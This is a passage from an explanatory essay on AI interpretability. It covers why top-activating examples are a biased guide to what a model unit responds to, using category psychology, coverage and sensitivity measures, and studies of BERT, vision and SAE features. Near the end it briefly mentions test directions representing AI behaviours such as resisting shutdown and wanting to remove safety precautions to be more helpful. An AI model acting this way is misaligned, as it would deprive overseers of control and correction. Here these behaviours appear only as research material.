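The exemplar model predicted typicality better than the average prototype, except for reptiles and kitchen utensils in some versions of the space. But the flying prototype did better than both in all 11 categories once the space had at least three dimensions. So a single point can predict typicality better than a sum over members if the point doesn't have to be their average.

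In most categories, the best point was farther from the neighbouring categories than the average was. Psychologists call such a point a *caricature*, because it exaggerates whatever sets the category apart. For instance, if birds differ from mammals partly in being smaller, a caricature of a bird would be smaller than the average bird.

Voorspoels and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. The flying prototype could use the positions of neighbouring categories, whereas the exemplar model only added up similarities within one category. An exemplar model that subtracted similarity to other categories might perform as well. However, all three models had the same number of adjustable parameters, so the flying prototype didn't perform better simply because it had more of them.

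Whichever model turns out to be correct, a caricature affects a learner the same way an ideal does in goal-derived categories, by making the best examples a poor guide to the average member.

### How a category's spread moves its edge

A model that stores only an average has no record of how much the members vary. An apple prototype might include a typical size, for example, but not the range of sizes. Hampton, in *Concepts as Prototypes*, lists this among the standard criticisms of prototype theory, but treats it as a reason to develop the theory, perhaps by adding information about variation, rather than to drop it.

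The exemplar model responds to variation among instances without storing that variation separately. In the worked example, the instances of A are at 2, 4 and 6, and the model puts the boundary at 6.52. Moving the instances closer together, to 3, 4 and 5, shifts the boundary to 6.15, and putting all three at 4 shifts it to 6.00. The best member is 4 in all three cases, and the simple prototype model always puts the boundary at 6.

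But the exemplar model doesn't always favour the more variable category. An item at 7 is halfway between the nearest A, at 6, and the B instances at 8. The exemplar model gives it only a 0.28 probability of being an A, because all three Bs are one step away and the other As are much further off. A person who considers spread might instead reason that a 7 would be very odd for a B, since every B so far has been at exactly 8, whereas As vary a lot. Rips's example of the pizza and the quarter seems to encourage this reasoning. A *distributional* model formalises it by estimating how likely each category is to produce an item at 7.

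Later experiments tested how people classify items in this kind of intermediate position. When people saw the instances one at a time, they tended to put the item in the less variable category, as the exemplar model predicts. When the experimenters made the difference in variability more obvious, people put the same item in the more variable category. Changing the categories' relative variability also shifted people's answers in ways that neither model could explain. People seem able to use either strategy, and how the examples are presented influences which one they choose.

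The overall shape of a category matters as well as its spread. In *Distributional Expectations and the Induction of Category Structure*, Flannagan, Fried and Holyoak (1986) taught people categories whose instances formed either a single bell-shaped cluster or several clusters. People learned the single cluster faster. Early in learning a category with several clusters, they answered as if it had only one. Learners therefore start out expecting a single cluster, and they need examples from outside the main cluster to correct that expectation.

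### Teaching with clear cases

Even if the best examples leave the boundary open, people can learn more from them than from a mix that includes borderline cases. In 2014 Adam Hornsby and Bradley Love taught novices to tell normal mammograms from cancerous ones. One group practised only on fairly unambiguous images, and the other on a representative range. On a test that included both easy and hard images, the group trained on clear cases was more accurate, but it had difficulty with images very unlike the ones it had studied.

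Hornsby and Love attribute the benefit to the limits of memory. People recall only a few past cases when they classify a new one, and recalling an ambiguous case can mislead them. Clear cases cause less confusion. But the novices saw labeled clear cases from both categories, which give far more information about the boundary than good examples of one category do.

A teacher can also give people the prototype directly. In two experiments with geometric shapes, some people learned only from instances, some learned the typical features of each category first, and others learned the features and instances together. The people who had learned the typical features used them, but they also judged new items by the instances they had seen. Giving people a prototype therefore doesn't stop them from storing instances.

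A learner that had only borderline cases would face a different problem. In the worked example, suppose B stays at 8 and the learner sees three instances of A, chosen in different ways.

| Instances of A shown | Best member inferred | Boundary, prototype model | Boundary, exemplar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 (all of A) | 4 | 6.00 | 6.52 |
| 4, 4, 4 (best only) | 4 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 6, 6, 6 (borderline only) | 6 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

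A learner who sees only borderline cases gets the centre wrong and extends A too far towards B. Seeing only the best cases gives the learner the right centre under both models, but whether the boundary is also right depends on which model describes the category.

### Recovering a category from its best members

If people judge membership by distance to an average, a learner needs little more than the best members of A to find its centre. Those members and the centre of B also determine the boundary in the example. Without B, there is nothing to divide S_A by, so the learner would need a threshold like Hampton's, which can't be determined from the best members of A.

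Top-activating examples may also be too specific. Hampton (2015) points out in *Categories, Prototypes and Exemplars* that a category's prototype isn't the same as its most typical member. A robin has a coloured breast, which isn't part of the idea of a bird. A learner who saw only robins would have to guess which of their features belong to birds in general. A mixture of good examples would help, because the features that differ between robins, sparrows and finches are unlikely to be essential.

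Under an exemplar model, the learner loses more. Every stored instance adds to S_A, and near the category's edge the poor examples add the most. In the full example, S_A for a new item at 6 is 1.15, of which the instance at 6 supplies 1.00. If the learner stores only the A at 4 but still has all three Bs, the probability that an item at 6 is an A falls from 0.74 to 0.25. Part of that drop comes from having fewer As than Bs, so a short list can shrink a category even if its members are well chosen.

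Sensitivity is also hard to recover from the best members, because it describes how judgements change with distance and the best members are all close together. With all the instances in memory, the exemplar model gives an item at 6 a probability of 0.58 of being an A if the sensitivity, c, is 0.5, and 0.95 if c is 2, but the best member is 4 in both cases.

The loss is greatest when a category has a small group of members far from the rest. Suppose A has three instances at 4 and one at 12, on the far side of B. The best member is still 4. An exemplar learner who has seen every instance gives a new item at 12 a 0.95 probability of being an A, but one who has seen only the three best members gives it 0.02. A prototype learner who has seen every instance gives it only 0.12, because the average of A's four instances is 6, which doesn't show that one of them was at 12.

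## What does keeping only the highest activations do to a sample?

A list of top-activating examples is a sample with a known bias, because we make it by sorting inputs by the activation of a unit in a network and keeping the highest. For any assumed pattern of activations, we can calculate what the list will contain. It is hard to say exactly what a set of good examples of birds or furniture leaves out, because people judge which examples are good.

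Let p(x) be how often an input x occurs in the collection, and s(x) the unit's activation on it. Keeping only the inputs above a cut-off m gives a sample from

p(x | s(x) > m)

For a list of 20, the cut-off falls just below the 20th highest activation, but people usually read a description as a claim about much more than the inputs above it. "This unit responds to bridges" suggests that the unit's weaker activations are about bridges too, and that it would activate on other passages about bridges. But its activation may be zero on some of those passages.

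The more often a unit activates, the more extreme its list of top examples is. Van der Ben and colleagues gave the describing model the ten highest-activating sentences for each feature, or all of them if there were fewer than ten. Such a list is complete for a feature with only eight activating sentences, but it omits nearly all of the activating sentences for a feature that is frequently active.

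### Coverage and sensitivity

Two proportions measure how well a description fits a unit. *Coverage* is the share of the unit's activations that fit the description, and *sensitivity* is the share of inputs fitting the description on which the unit activates:

coverage = P(description fits | unit active)

sensitivity = P(unit active | description fits)

Coverage is the fraction of inputs activating the unit that fit the description, and sensitivity is the fraction of inputs fitting the description that activate the unit.

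Papers use several names for these quantities, and the same name can mean opposite things. Templeton and colleagues treat the unit as a detector of a concept. They use "specificity" for how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active, and "sensitivity" for how reliably the feature activates on text that matches the description. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) instead treat the description as a predictor of the unit. Precision is the share of a predictor's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases it finds. Precision therefore means the unit's sensitivity when the description is the predictor, but the description's coverage when the unit is the predictor.

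| Source | What the score is for | Word for coverage | Word for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | The unit, as a detector of the concept | Specificity | Sensitivity |
| Gao and colleagues | The description, as a predictor of the unit | Recall | Precision |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | The description, as a predictor of the unit | Recall | Precision |
| Standard usage for a classifier | The unit, as a detector of the concept | Precision | Recall |

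"Specificity" is also a medical term for the share of healthy people who test negative. A unit can score very high on that measure and still have low coverage, as the next example shows.

### A unit that responds to two things

Suppose a unit activates on 10,000 of the 10 million tokens in a collection. On 1,000 of them, the text is about concept A, and the activations average 8. On the other 9,000, the text is about a related concept B, and the activations average 3. Both sets of activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

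The top 20 will almost certainly all be A. They are the highest 2% of the A activations, which puts the cut-off at about 10.05. To make the list, a B token's activation would have to be seven standard deviations above the B average, and the chance that any of the 9,000 B tokens reaches that level is about one in 100 million. A careful reader will therefore describe the unit as "A", which fits every example on the list but only 10% of the unit's activations.

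The next table shows how the share of A changes as the cut-off comes down.

| Cut-off | Activations above it | Share that are A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 100% |
| 6 | 989 | 99% |
| 5 | 1,203 | 83% |
| 4 | 2,428 | 41% |
| 3 | 5,500 | 18% |
| None | 10,000 | 10% |

A somewhat longer list wouldn't help much, because the first B typically ranks around 900th. About 17 of the 1,000 highest activations would be B, so a random sample of 15 from them would miss B roughly three times in four. Sampling from the whole range of activations would reveal B immediately.

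Searching more text makes the list less representative, whereas more data usually makes a sample more so. The list has a fixed length, so it covers a smaller share of the activations as their number grows. With 100 million tokens, there would be 10,000 A activations, and the top 20 would come from the highest 0.2% of them, above about 10.9.

B accounts for most of the unit's output, though it may still matter less because its activations are weaker. The activations sum to about 8,000 for A and 27,000 for B, so A contributes 23% of the total.

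Sensitivity depends on inputs that no list of activations contains. Suppose A occurs 4,000 times in the collection and the unit activates on 1,000 of these, so the sensitivity of the description "A" is 25%. With the same 1,000 activations, sensitivity would be 100% if A occurred only 1,000 times and 1% if it occurred 100,000 times. The top 20 would be the same in all three cases, and so would a list of all 10,000 activations, because the occurrences of A that the unit misses have an activation of zero.

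Adding a few random inputs with zero activation hardly helps. Van der Ben and colleagues, for example, score each description on activating sentences and ten random sentences that don't activate the feature. In the worked example, 3,000 of the 9,990,000 tokens with zero activation are about A, so ten chosen at random have about a 0.3% chance of including one. To measure sensitivity, a researcher has to look for occurrences of A whether or not the unit activates on them.

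Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring sensitivity at scale because unbiased text about a concept is hard to produce. They also point out that a feature may represent something narrower than its description, in which case it won't respond reliably to text chosen to match the description.

The unit would still have a specificity of 99.9% by the medical definition, because it stays at zero on 9,987,000 of the 9,996,000 tokens that aren't about A. Nearly any rarely active unit would get a similar figure for nearly any concept.

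### Descriptions that are too broad

The description "A" is too narrow because it leaves out B, and too broad because it includes 3,000 occurrences of A that don't activate the unit. Someone who looks only at activating inputs can find the first mistake by reading far enough down the list, but they can't find the second.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron activates only on the pets, which are the dogs and the cat.

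| Description | Coverage | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% |

Someone who sees only the three activating images has no reason to prefer "pet" to "animal" or "physical object", since all three descriptions fit equally well. Yet Oikarinen and colleagues say that perhaps the most common way to check a description is to show people highly activating inputs and ask whether the description fits them. This measures only how well the description covers inputs at the top of the activation range.

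They tested how much this matters on neurons in vision and language models. For each neuron, they took the correct concept and marked extra, randomly chosen inputs as fitting it, roughly doubling the number marked. A good score should fall after this change. The coverage score didn't fall for any neuron. The correlation between the concept and the neuron's activations fell for 99.9% of neurons when the test inputs were a uniform sample, but for only 60% when half of the inputs came from the highest 0.2% of activations and half were random. Oversampling the highest activations can therefore make a score miss errors that it would detect on a uniform sample.

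A score that counts both kinds of mistake is the number of inputs that activate the unit and fit the description, divided by the number that do either or both. "Pet" gets 1 and "animal" gets 0.5. In the worked example, "A" gets 1,000/13,000, or about 0.08, even though it fits all of the top 20.

Gao and colleagues describe a language model feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". A description that covers every use of "stop" still gets a high score from the simulation method that OpenAI used for GPT-2. They expect such failures to become more severe in larger SAEs, whose features are more specific.

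To measure both proportions with little compute, Gao and colleagues wrote descriptions as short patterns of tokens, with wildcards for tokens that didn't matter. They built each pattern from a random sample of a feature's activations rather than the highest ones. For one feature, sensitivity was 97% but coverage was only 56%, so the pattern was nearly always right when it applied but missed almost half of the activations. For another, sensitivity was 6% and coverage was 5%. A random sample lets researchers estimate coverage, but it doesn't guarantee a good description.

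### A cut-off or a gradual preference

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to favour high activations. One keeps only inputs above a cut-off, and the other makes strongly activating inputs more likely without excluding the rest. The paper is about images, but the mathematics applies to any kind of input.

Their starting point is that a set of examples should have high activations and otherwise stay as close as possible to the natural distribution, p. They measure closeness with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. It is zero when two distributions are identical, and infinite when the first gives some probability to inputs that the second rules out. If every example must have an activation above m, the closest distribution to p is the *truncated* one:

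q(x) = p(x)·1[s(x) > m] / p(E_m)

Here 1[s(x) > m] is 1 for inputs above the cut-off and 0 for the rest, and p(E_m) is the probability that an input is above it. The resulting distribution is p(x | s(x) > m), so a top list is a sample from it.

If only the average activation has to reach a target, the closest distribution is the *tilted* one:

q(x) = p(x)·exp(β·s(x)) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how strongly the sample favours high activations. When β is 0, the result is p. When β is 0.5, an input with an activation 2 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times as much extra weight. Zhou and colleagues prove three results about the two distributions.

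**Crowding.** A truncated sample tends to bunch up just above the cut-off. The share of it that lies within a small distance δ of m is approximately h(m)·δ, where

h(m) = f(m) / ∫ₘ^∞ f(u) du

and f is the density of the activations. This ratio, the *hazard rate*, compares the density at the cut-off with the total probability above it. Tilting multiplies the density by exp(βu), which is larger for higher activations, so a smaller share of the inputs above m lies close to m.

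In the worked example, about 15 of the top 20 activations lie within 0.5 of the cut-off at 10.05. Zhou and colleagues call examples near a cut-off "just-barely-activated". That term is misleading for a short top list, because the 15 examples that only just made this one are still among the strongest 0.2% of the unit's activations.

A hard cut-off is unstable, because any increase that excludes some inputs makes the KL divergence between the old and new distributions infinite. With tilting, a small change in β produces only a small divergence.

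The problem is less severe than the infinity suggests. Zhou and colleagues also use the *total variation distance*, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. When the cut-off rises, this distance equals the share of the sample removed, so removing the lowest of 20 examples changes the distribution by 0.05. Truncation is still less stable than tilting by this measure, at least when activations follow a bell curve. If the cut-off is at or above the average, the truncated distribution changes more than three times as fast as the tilted one for the same rise in average activation, and the difference grows as the cut-off rises.

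A small change in the cut-off can change the sample without changing the description much. The effect depends on whether the cut-off crosses a point where the content changes. In the worked example, lowering the cut-off from 10 to 9 adds about 136 inputs, all of them A, while lowering it from 5 to 4 halves the share of A.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes neurons in the image model ResNet-50 using images on which the activation is high compared with the neuron's median. Raising the required ratio of activation to median from 4 to 12 barely affected the quality of the descriptions. For example, one similarity score stayed between 0.78 and 0.80. But all the ratios tested favour strong activations, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if weak ones were included.

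When the tilted and truncated distributions have the same average activation, the tilted one is at least as close to the distribution of natural images, p, as measured by KL divergence. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the tilted distribution is the closest to p of all distributions with that average. Zhou and colleagues call this closeness "interpretability", but the proof doesn't establish whether people understand the examples better.

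Tilting does not solve the problem of coverage either. Tilting the whole collection in the worked example with β = 1 gives an average activation of about 3. Roughly 66% of the sample would then be tokens on which the unit is at zero, 32% would be A and 2% would be B. A would make up 94% of the tokens that activate the unit, instead of its true 10%. A rarely active unit needs a large β to raise its average activation much above zero, and a β that large also gives A much more weight than B.

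Tilting has another limit when the examples come from a fixed dataset. As β increases, more of the weight goes to the example with the highest activation, until the method produces a top list with one entry. This is one reason Zhou and colleagues generate new images with a diffusion model steered towards high activations, instead of reweighting existing images.

### The toy experiment

Zhou and colleagues checked their results on an artificial two-dimensional example. The inputs are points in four round clusters, one in each quarter of the plane. Each point's score depends only on its direction from the centre. The score is 0 towards the upper-right cluster and rises to 8 in the opposite direction, with an average of 4 over all the points. They adjusted the cut-off and β so that the truncated and tilted distributions had the same average score, first 5, then 6, then 7.

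| Average score | Distribution | Share of points above the cut-off that lie within 0.05 of it | Distance from the original distribution | Change when the average rises by 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Truncated | 1.03% | 0.203 | 0.017 |
| 5 | Tilted | 1.01% | 0.150 | 0.013 |
| 6 | Truncated | 1.40% | 0.418 | 0.032 |
| 6 | Tilted | 1.04% | 0.314 | 0.015 |
| 7 | Truncated | 1.86% | 0.620 | 0.035 |
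| 7 | Tilted | 0.83% | 0.510 | 0.019 |

The last two columns are total variation distances. Tilting does better on all three measures at every level, as the theory predicts. The difference in crowding is negligible at an average of 5, but at 7 the truncated distribution has more than twice as many points close to the cut-off as the tilted one.

These cut-offs are much milder than the one used to make a list of top examples. A truncated distribution's distance from the original equals the share of inputs removed, so the experiment kept about 80%, 58% and 38% of the points. A list of 20 examples from 10 million tokens keeps 0.0002%. The theory suggests that truncation does worse at such extremes, but the experiment doesn't test that.

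The experiment also uses a smooth function that the researchers chose as its score, rather than the activation of a real unit. This score is almost never zero, unlike the activation of an SAE feature. Nobody wrote a description from the points, so the experiment can't show that truncation leads to worse descriptions. Zhou and colleagues do illustrate the concern with a real vision feature, but only one. The images generated for it shift from tennis courts to tennis balls as activation rises.

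### When the top is a fair sample

The highest activations give the right coverage if a description fits equally often at every level of activation:

P(description fits | s) is the same for all s > 0

This holds when a unit responds to one thing and only the strength of the response varies. If the unit in the worked example had no B activations, the top 20 would still be unusually strong, but they would be the right kind of input. The label "A" would have 100% coverage. Its sensitivity would still be 25%, because the unit would still miss 3,000 occurrences of A.

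Small departures from this condition can have large effects. If B's activations averaged 8, like A's, about 18 of the top 20 examples would be B, which matches its true share. If they averaged 7, one standard deviation lower, only about six would be B, and A would fill most of the list despite accounting for only 10% of the activations.

Two concepts with the same average activation can still be unequally represented in the list if one varies more. Suppose A and B both average 8, but A's activations have a standard deviation of 2 and B's have a standard deviation of 1. Nearly all of the top 20 would again be A, because more of its activations are far above the average.

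Researchers with labelled text can check how far apart a unit's activations for different concepts are. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider et al.) compares these distributions in SAEs and in the models they are trained on, using a score for how well the concepts separate. Clear separation is usually useful because it lets researchers tell two concepts apart by the strength of the activation. But when one unit responds to both concepts, clear separation also keeps the one with weaker activations out of the top examples.

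Even a unit with only one cause can mislead a reader if something else strengthens its response. Suppose a unit activates on every mention of a bridge, but more strongly when the bridge has a name. The top 20 examples might all be famous bridges, and a reader could reasonably label the unit "famous bridges". The reader would have to compare strong activations with weaker ones to find out whether the name is part of what the unit responds to or only strengthens the response.

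## How well do top examples identify what a unit responds to?

Someone who has studied a unit's top-activating examples should be able to predict how the unit responds to a new input. Researchers at the University of Tübingen tested this on vision models, and people did well. The evidence for language models is more mixed. In the study that prompted much of the concern about top examples, a neuron's top sentences had an obvious theme, but the theme changed completely when the researchers searched a different collection of text.

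### Predicting how a vision unit responds

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) showed people images that strongly activate a unit in the image model Inception V1. They then showed two new photographs and asked which one also strongly activates the unit. Guessing would give the right answer half the time. People were right 92% of the time when the example images were top-activating photographs, and 82% of the time when they were synthetic images made by activation maximisation.

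Even a single image helped. People were right 73% of the time with an ordinary photograph and 65% with a synthetic image, so photographs were again more useful.

The test is easy in one respect, though, because one of the two new photographs activated the unit very strongly and the other hardly at all. People only had to recognise more inputs like the top examples. The unit in the earlier worked example activates strongly on A and weakly on B, and someone who had seen twenty A examples would pass this test without learning that the unit also responds to B.

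The same group set a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). People saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different place, and had to say which patch changed the unit's activation more. To answer, they needed to know which part of the image the unit responds to, such as a dog's head or the grass behind it. People who saw no examples were right 60% of the time, presumably because the patch covering the main object is a good guess. Top-activating images, whether photographs or synthetic, raised this only to about 67%. People can therefore use top examples to find another strongly activating image much more reliably than to work out which part of it the unit responds to.

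In 2023 Zimmermann and two colleagues collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine vision models. Units in newer and larger models were no easier to predict than those in a model from almost a decade earlier. Answers were less accurate when the test photographs were less extreme.

Synthetic images can also be manipulated to mislead. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks in which the synthetic image for a unit showed an arbitrary pattern unrelated to how the network handles photographs. A top-activating photograph at least shows a real response to an ordinary input.

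### One neuron, three themes

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model from Google. BERT places a marker at the start of every sentence, and researchers often summarize the whole sentence with the marker's state in the last layer, a list of 768 numbers. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences on which it was highest.

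One of their examples is neuron 221. Its top sentences had a clear theme in each collection they describe, but never the same one.

| Collection | Sentences | What top sentences for neuron 221 have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | They report a historical event and begin with a date |
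| Online novels | 198,085 | Someone takes an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat |
| Random Wikipedia text | 203,736 | (no example given) |

A researcher who had searched only Quora would have concluded that this neuron responds to song titles, and would have found nothing in the top examples to cast doubt on that.

To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction in the same space, or ten sentences picked at random. The two people knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples or picked at random. A pattern was any property shared by at least three of the sentences, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length.

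| Set of ten sentences | Sets judged | Both people found a pattern | Only one person did | Average number of sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

People found patterns much more often in top lists than in random sentences, so they weren't just seeing patterns everywhere. But they found patterns as often in the top lists for random directions as in those for neurons, and there is no reason to think BERT uses a randomly chosen direction to represent anything. A theme in a neuron's top ten examples is therefore poor evidence that the neuron represents that theme.

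Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections, after the researchers merged patterns that meant the same thing, so neuron 221 isn't unusual.

With only 25 lists, the true share of neuron lists with a theme could be anywhere from about 61% to 91%, so neurons might have themes somewhat more or less often than random directions do. Whichever is true, random directions had themes far more often than random sentences did, which undermines the inference from a theme to a meaning.

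### Where the themes come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes, one of which is that each collection covers a narrow range of English. When they plotted the sentences by their BERT states, the four collections formed separate clusters, and a simple classifier could usually tell which collection a sentence came from. The sentences furthest along a given direction are therefore questions in one collection and bits of narrative in another.

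Activation strength didn't always reveal the problem. For every neuron, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ranges of the top ten activations from each pair of collections. The ranges overlapped in 38% of cases, so a researcher couldn't dismiss one theme as the weaker response. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one collection activated the neuron more strongly than all ten from the other, so a top-ten search of both collections together would have returned sentences from only one.

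This explains why the themes differ between collections, but not why each collection has themes. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that themes appear because BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentence furthest along a direction therefore probably has similar sentences near it that are also far along that direction. The top ten then contain a cluster of similar sentences that happens to lie at the edge of the collection.

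They distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept:

- A *global* concept becomes more common as one moves along a direction, wherever one starts.
- A *dataset-level* concept does so only in the region that one collection occupies.
- A *local* concept is just a cluster, with no direction along which it becomes more common.

A top-ten list can look the same in all three cases, but only a global concept would justify naming the neuron after it.

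One test of whether themes came from clusters compared how close a direction's top ten sentences were to one another with how close each was to its nearest neighbours in the full space. If the top ten form a cluster, the two sets of distances should overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 for directions whose top sentences had a theme and 0.010 for the rest. This difference is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004), but both scores are low, and in two of the four collections taken alone the difference could have been chance. The test gives the cluster explanation some support but does not firmly establish it.

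BERT does have some directions with a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent across the groups. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs. That is far above chance, because a pair would almost never show a steady trend in all four by accident, but it is a small fraction of the trends found in any one collection.

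The tokens that changed most consistently were mostly ordinary ones such as "can", "is" and "that". A reader is unlikely to notice them in a list of ten sentences, where a shared topic stands out much more. Ten sentences also wouldn't help much if a direction combined ten concepts, because each sentence might show a different one.

The third cause is the people reading the lists. The study's six annotators averaged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per list, so some of the themes must have depended on who was reading. Later pipelines use a language model to read the lists, which makes the readings more uniform but doesn't guarantee that the themes are real.

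### The same few sentences at the top

A small number of unusual sentences filled much of the top lists. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how far each Quora question was, on average, from all the others. The most distant 1% filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. One question, about a line in a Dr. Dre song, was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons.

A sentence far from all the others is likely to have extreme values along many directions, whatever those directions represent. This is why the annotators kept seeing the same themes for different neurons, including nested quotation marks, film plots and equations. The song questions for neuron 221 also have nested quotation marks, so they may be among its top examples partly because they are unusual sentences for Quora.

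The illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed outliers, whether they left out the most distant 1% of sentences or 10%. But the overlap is easy to check for in other models. If the same passage is at the top for dozens of unrelated units, it is probably weak evidence of what any of them responds to.

### Does the BERT result carry over to other units?

These figures may not apply directly to the features in current research. Bolukbasi and colleagues used a single state from the last layer to summarise each whole sentence, while most researchers now study the state at each token in a middle layer. The team also looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believed the illusion occurred there too, but they left token-level states for future work.

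A BERT neuron is also never really off. It has a value for every sentence, usually between −1 and 1, so a top-ten list for the Quora collection contains only ten of 164,246 values. An SAE feature is usually at zero, so any activation is informative, and if the feature is rarely active, ten examples can be a large share of its activations.

Broader collections may also reduce the effect. If someone searches all four collections together, each neuron has only one list, so there are no contradictions between lists. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the sentences about dates or briefcases would have the same activations as before and would only be missing from the list. Keeping the collections separate, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend, makes the disagreement visible.

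The comparison with random directions can be used for any kind of unit. It requires few resources and shows how often a convincing theme would appear if the unit meant nothing in particular.

### Redrawing the examples

Van der Ben and colleagues ran a related test on SAE features in July 2026, using the small language model Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. For each feature, they took the 100 passages with the highest activations and drew ten at random. They had a language model describe the feature from those ten, then scored the description. They repeated this with five different draws. All the examples for a feature came from the top of its activation range, so the results should have been similar each time.

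They measure how stable the scores are with a reliability figure, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps the same score across draws, and around 0 or slightly negative if a feature's scores on two draws are no more alike than the scores of two different features. They treat anything below 0.5 as poor.

| What changed | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
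|---|---|---|---|---|
| The draw of ten examples | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| The text collection | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| The model writing the description | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| The wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Rewording a description made little difference, but drawing new examples changed the scores almost completely, and the rankings hardly carried over from one draw to the next. After rewording, about seven of the ten best-scoring features on Pythia stayed in place under simulation, and about nine under detection.

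For feature 2208 in Pythia, all five draws of top examples led to nearly identical descriptions, which suggests that the draws gave similar pictures of the feature. The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that this noise came from the passages used for scoring.

The average scores also suggest a problem with the procedure. Average detection scores were stable but average simulation scores were not, although Van der Ben and colleagues describe average scores as stable under most conditions. Over the five draws, the average simulation score was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. The same draws did well and badly on both models, which is odd because the models have entirely different features. Much of the variation probably came from something common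 to all the features in a draw, such as which ranks from the top 100 it included. That can't be the whole explanation, because a shift that affected every feature equally would have left the features' rankings unchanged.

Across all the Pythia features, descriptions from different draws had an average similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.94 for deliberate paraphrases and 0.84 for descriptions from different collections. The similarity model rarely scores a pair of short English texts below about 0.7, so descriptions that score 0.84 can still have real differences in meaning.

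Some features did get different descriptions from different collections, much as neuron 221 would have. Feature 3070 in Pythia is one of them.

| Collection | Description of feature 3070 | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile (mixed text) | Descriptions of products, services or technical processes | 0.81 |
| C4 (web pages) | Promotional or descriptive text for businesses and products | 0.74 |
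| Wikipedia | Disclosures, revelations or directives | 0.44 |
| GitHub (code) | Comments in assembly language | 0.74 |

Three of the four descriptions score well on text from their own collection. A researcher who used only one collection would have had no warning that the others lead to a different description.

A feature's description may also change between collections because each description is too narrow. Feature 7223 seemed to respond to bacteria, diseases and infections in three of the collections, and to computer viruses in the collection of code. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that it responds to a general idea of a virus or infection.

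Each collection had only 10,000 passages of 32 tokens. Of the 258 features that activated in the sample from the Pile, only 143 did so on at least ten passages. Many features therefore had fewer than 100 activating passages to draw from. This shortage may cause some of the instability, and repeating the test with a larger collection would show how much.

### Text written to activate a direction

In most of these studies nobody knows what the unit represents, so researchers can check whether descriptions are consistent but not whether they are correct. In November 2026, De Schamphelaere and colleagues avoided this problem when testing a model they had trained to write activating passages for any direction. They used directions whose meaning they already knew.

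Their main test used *steering vectors*, directions that researchers add to a model's internal state to push its output towards a concept. To make one, they averaged the state over 48 texts that express a concept, did the same for 48 texts that don't, and subtracted the second average from the first. They then looked for texts that activate this direction, either by asking the trained model to write them or by searching a corpus of 10 million tokens. A language model read the texts and chose the concept from a list of ten, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

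| Texts shown to the judge | Correct with one text | Correct with eight texts |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the trained model | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| Top-activating passages from the corpus | 42.8% | 61.4% |
| Other texts known to express the concept | 95.8% | 99.4% |

These results are for 334 concepts in ordinary text. For all 500 concepts, including those from code and mathematics, the figures for eight texts were 85.0% for the trained model and 48.8% for the corpus search. The gap was similar for 119 directions that represent behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, where the figures were 83.7% and 51.3%.

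For nearly four in ten of the text concepts, a judge who saw the eight best passages in the corpus picked the wrong answer. One of the behaviour directions represented a desire to remove safety precautions to be more helpful. The top corpus passage for it was a religious text about repentance and good deeds, and the judge took it to be about following moral rules. The trained model wrote about restrictions limiting the good that could be done, which is much closer to what the direction represented.

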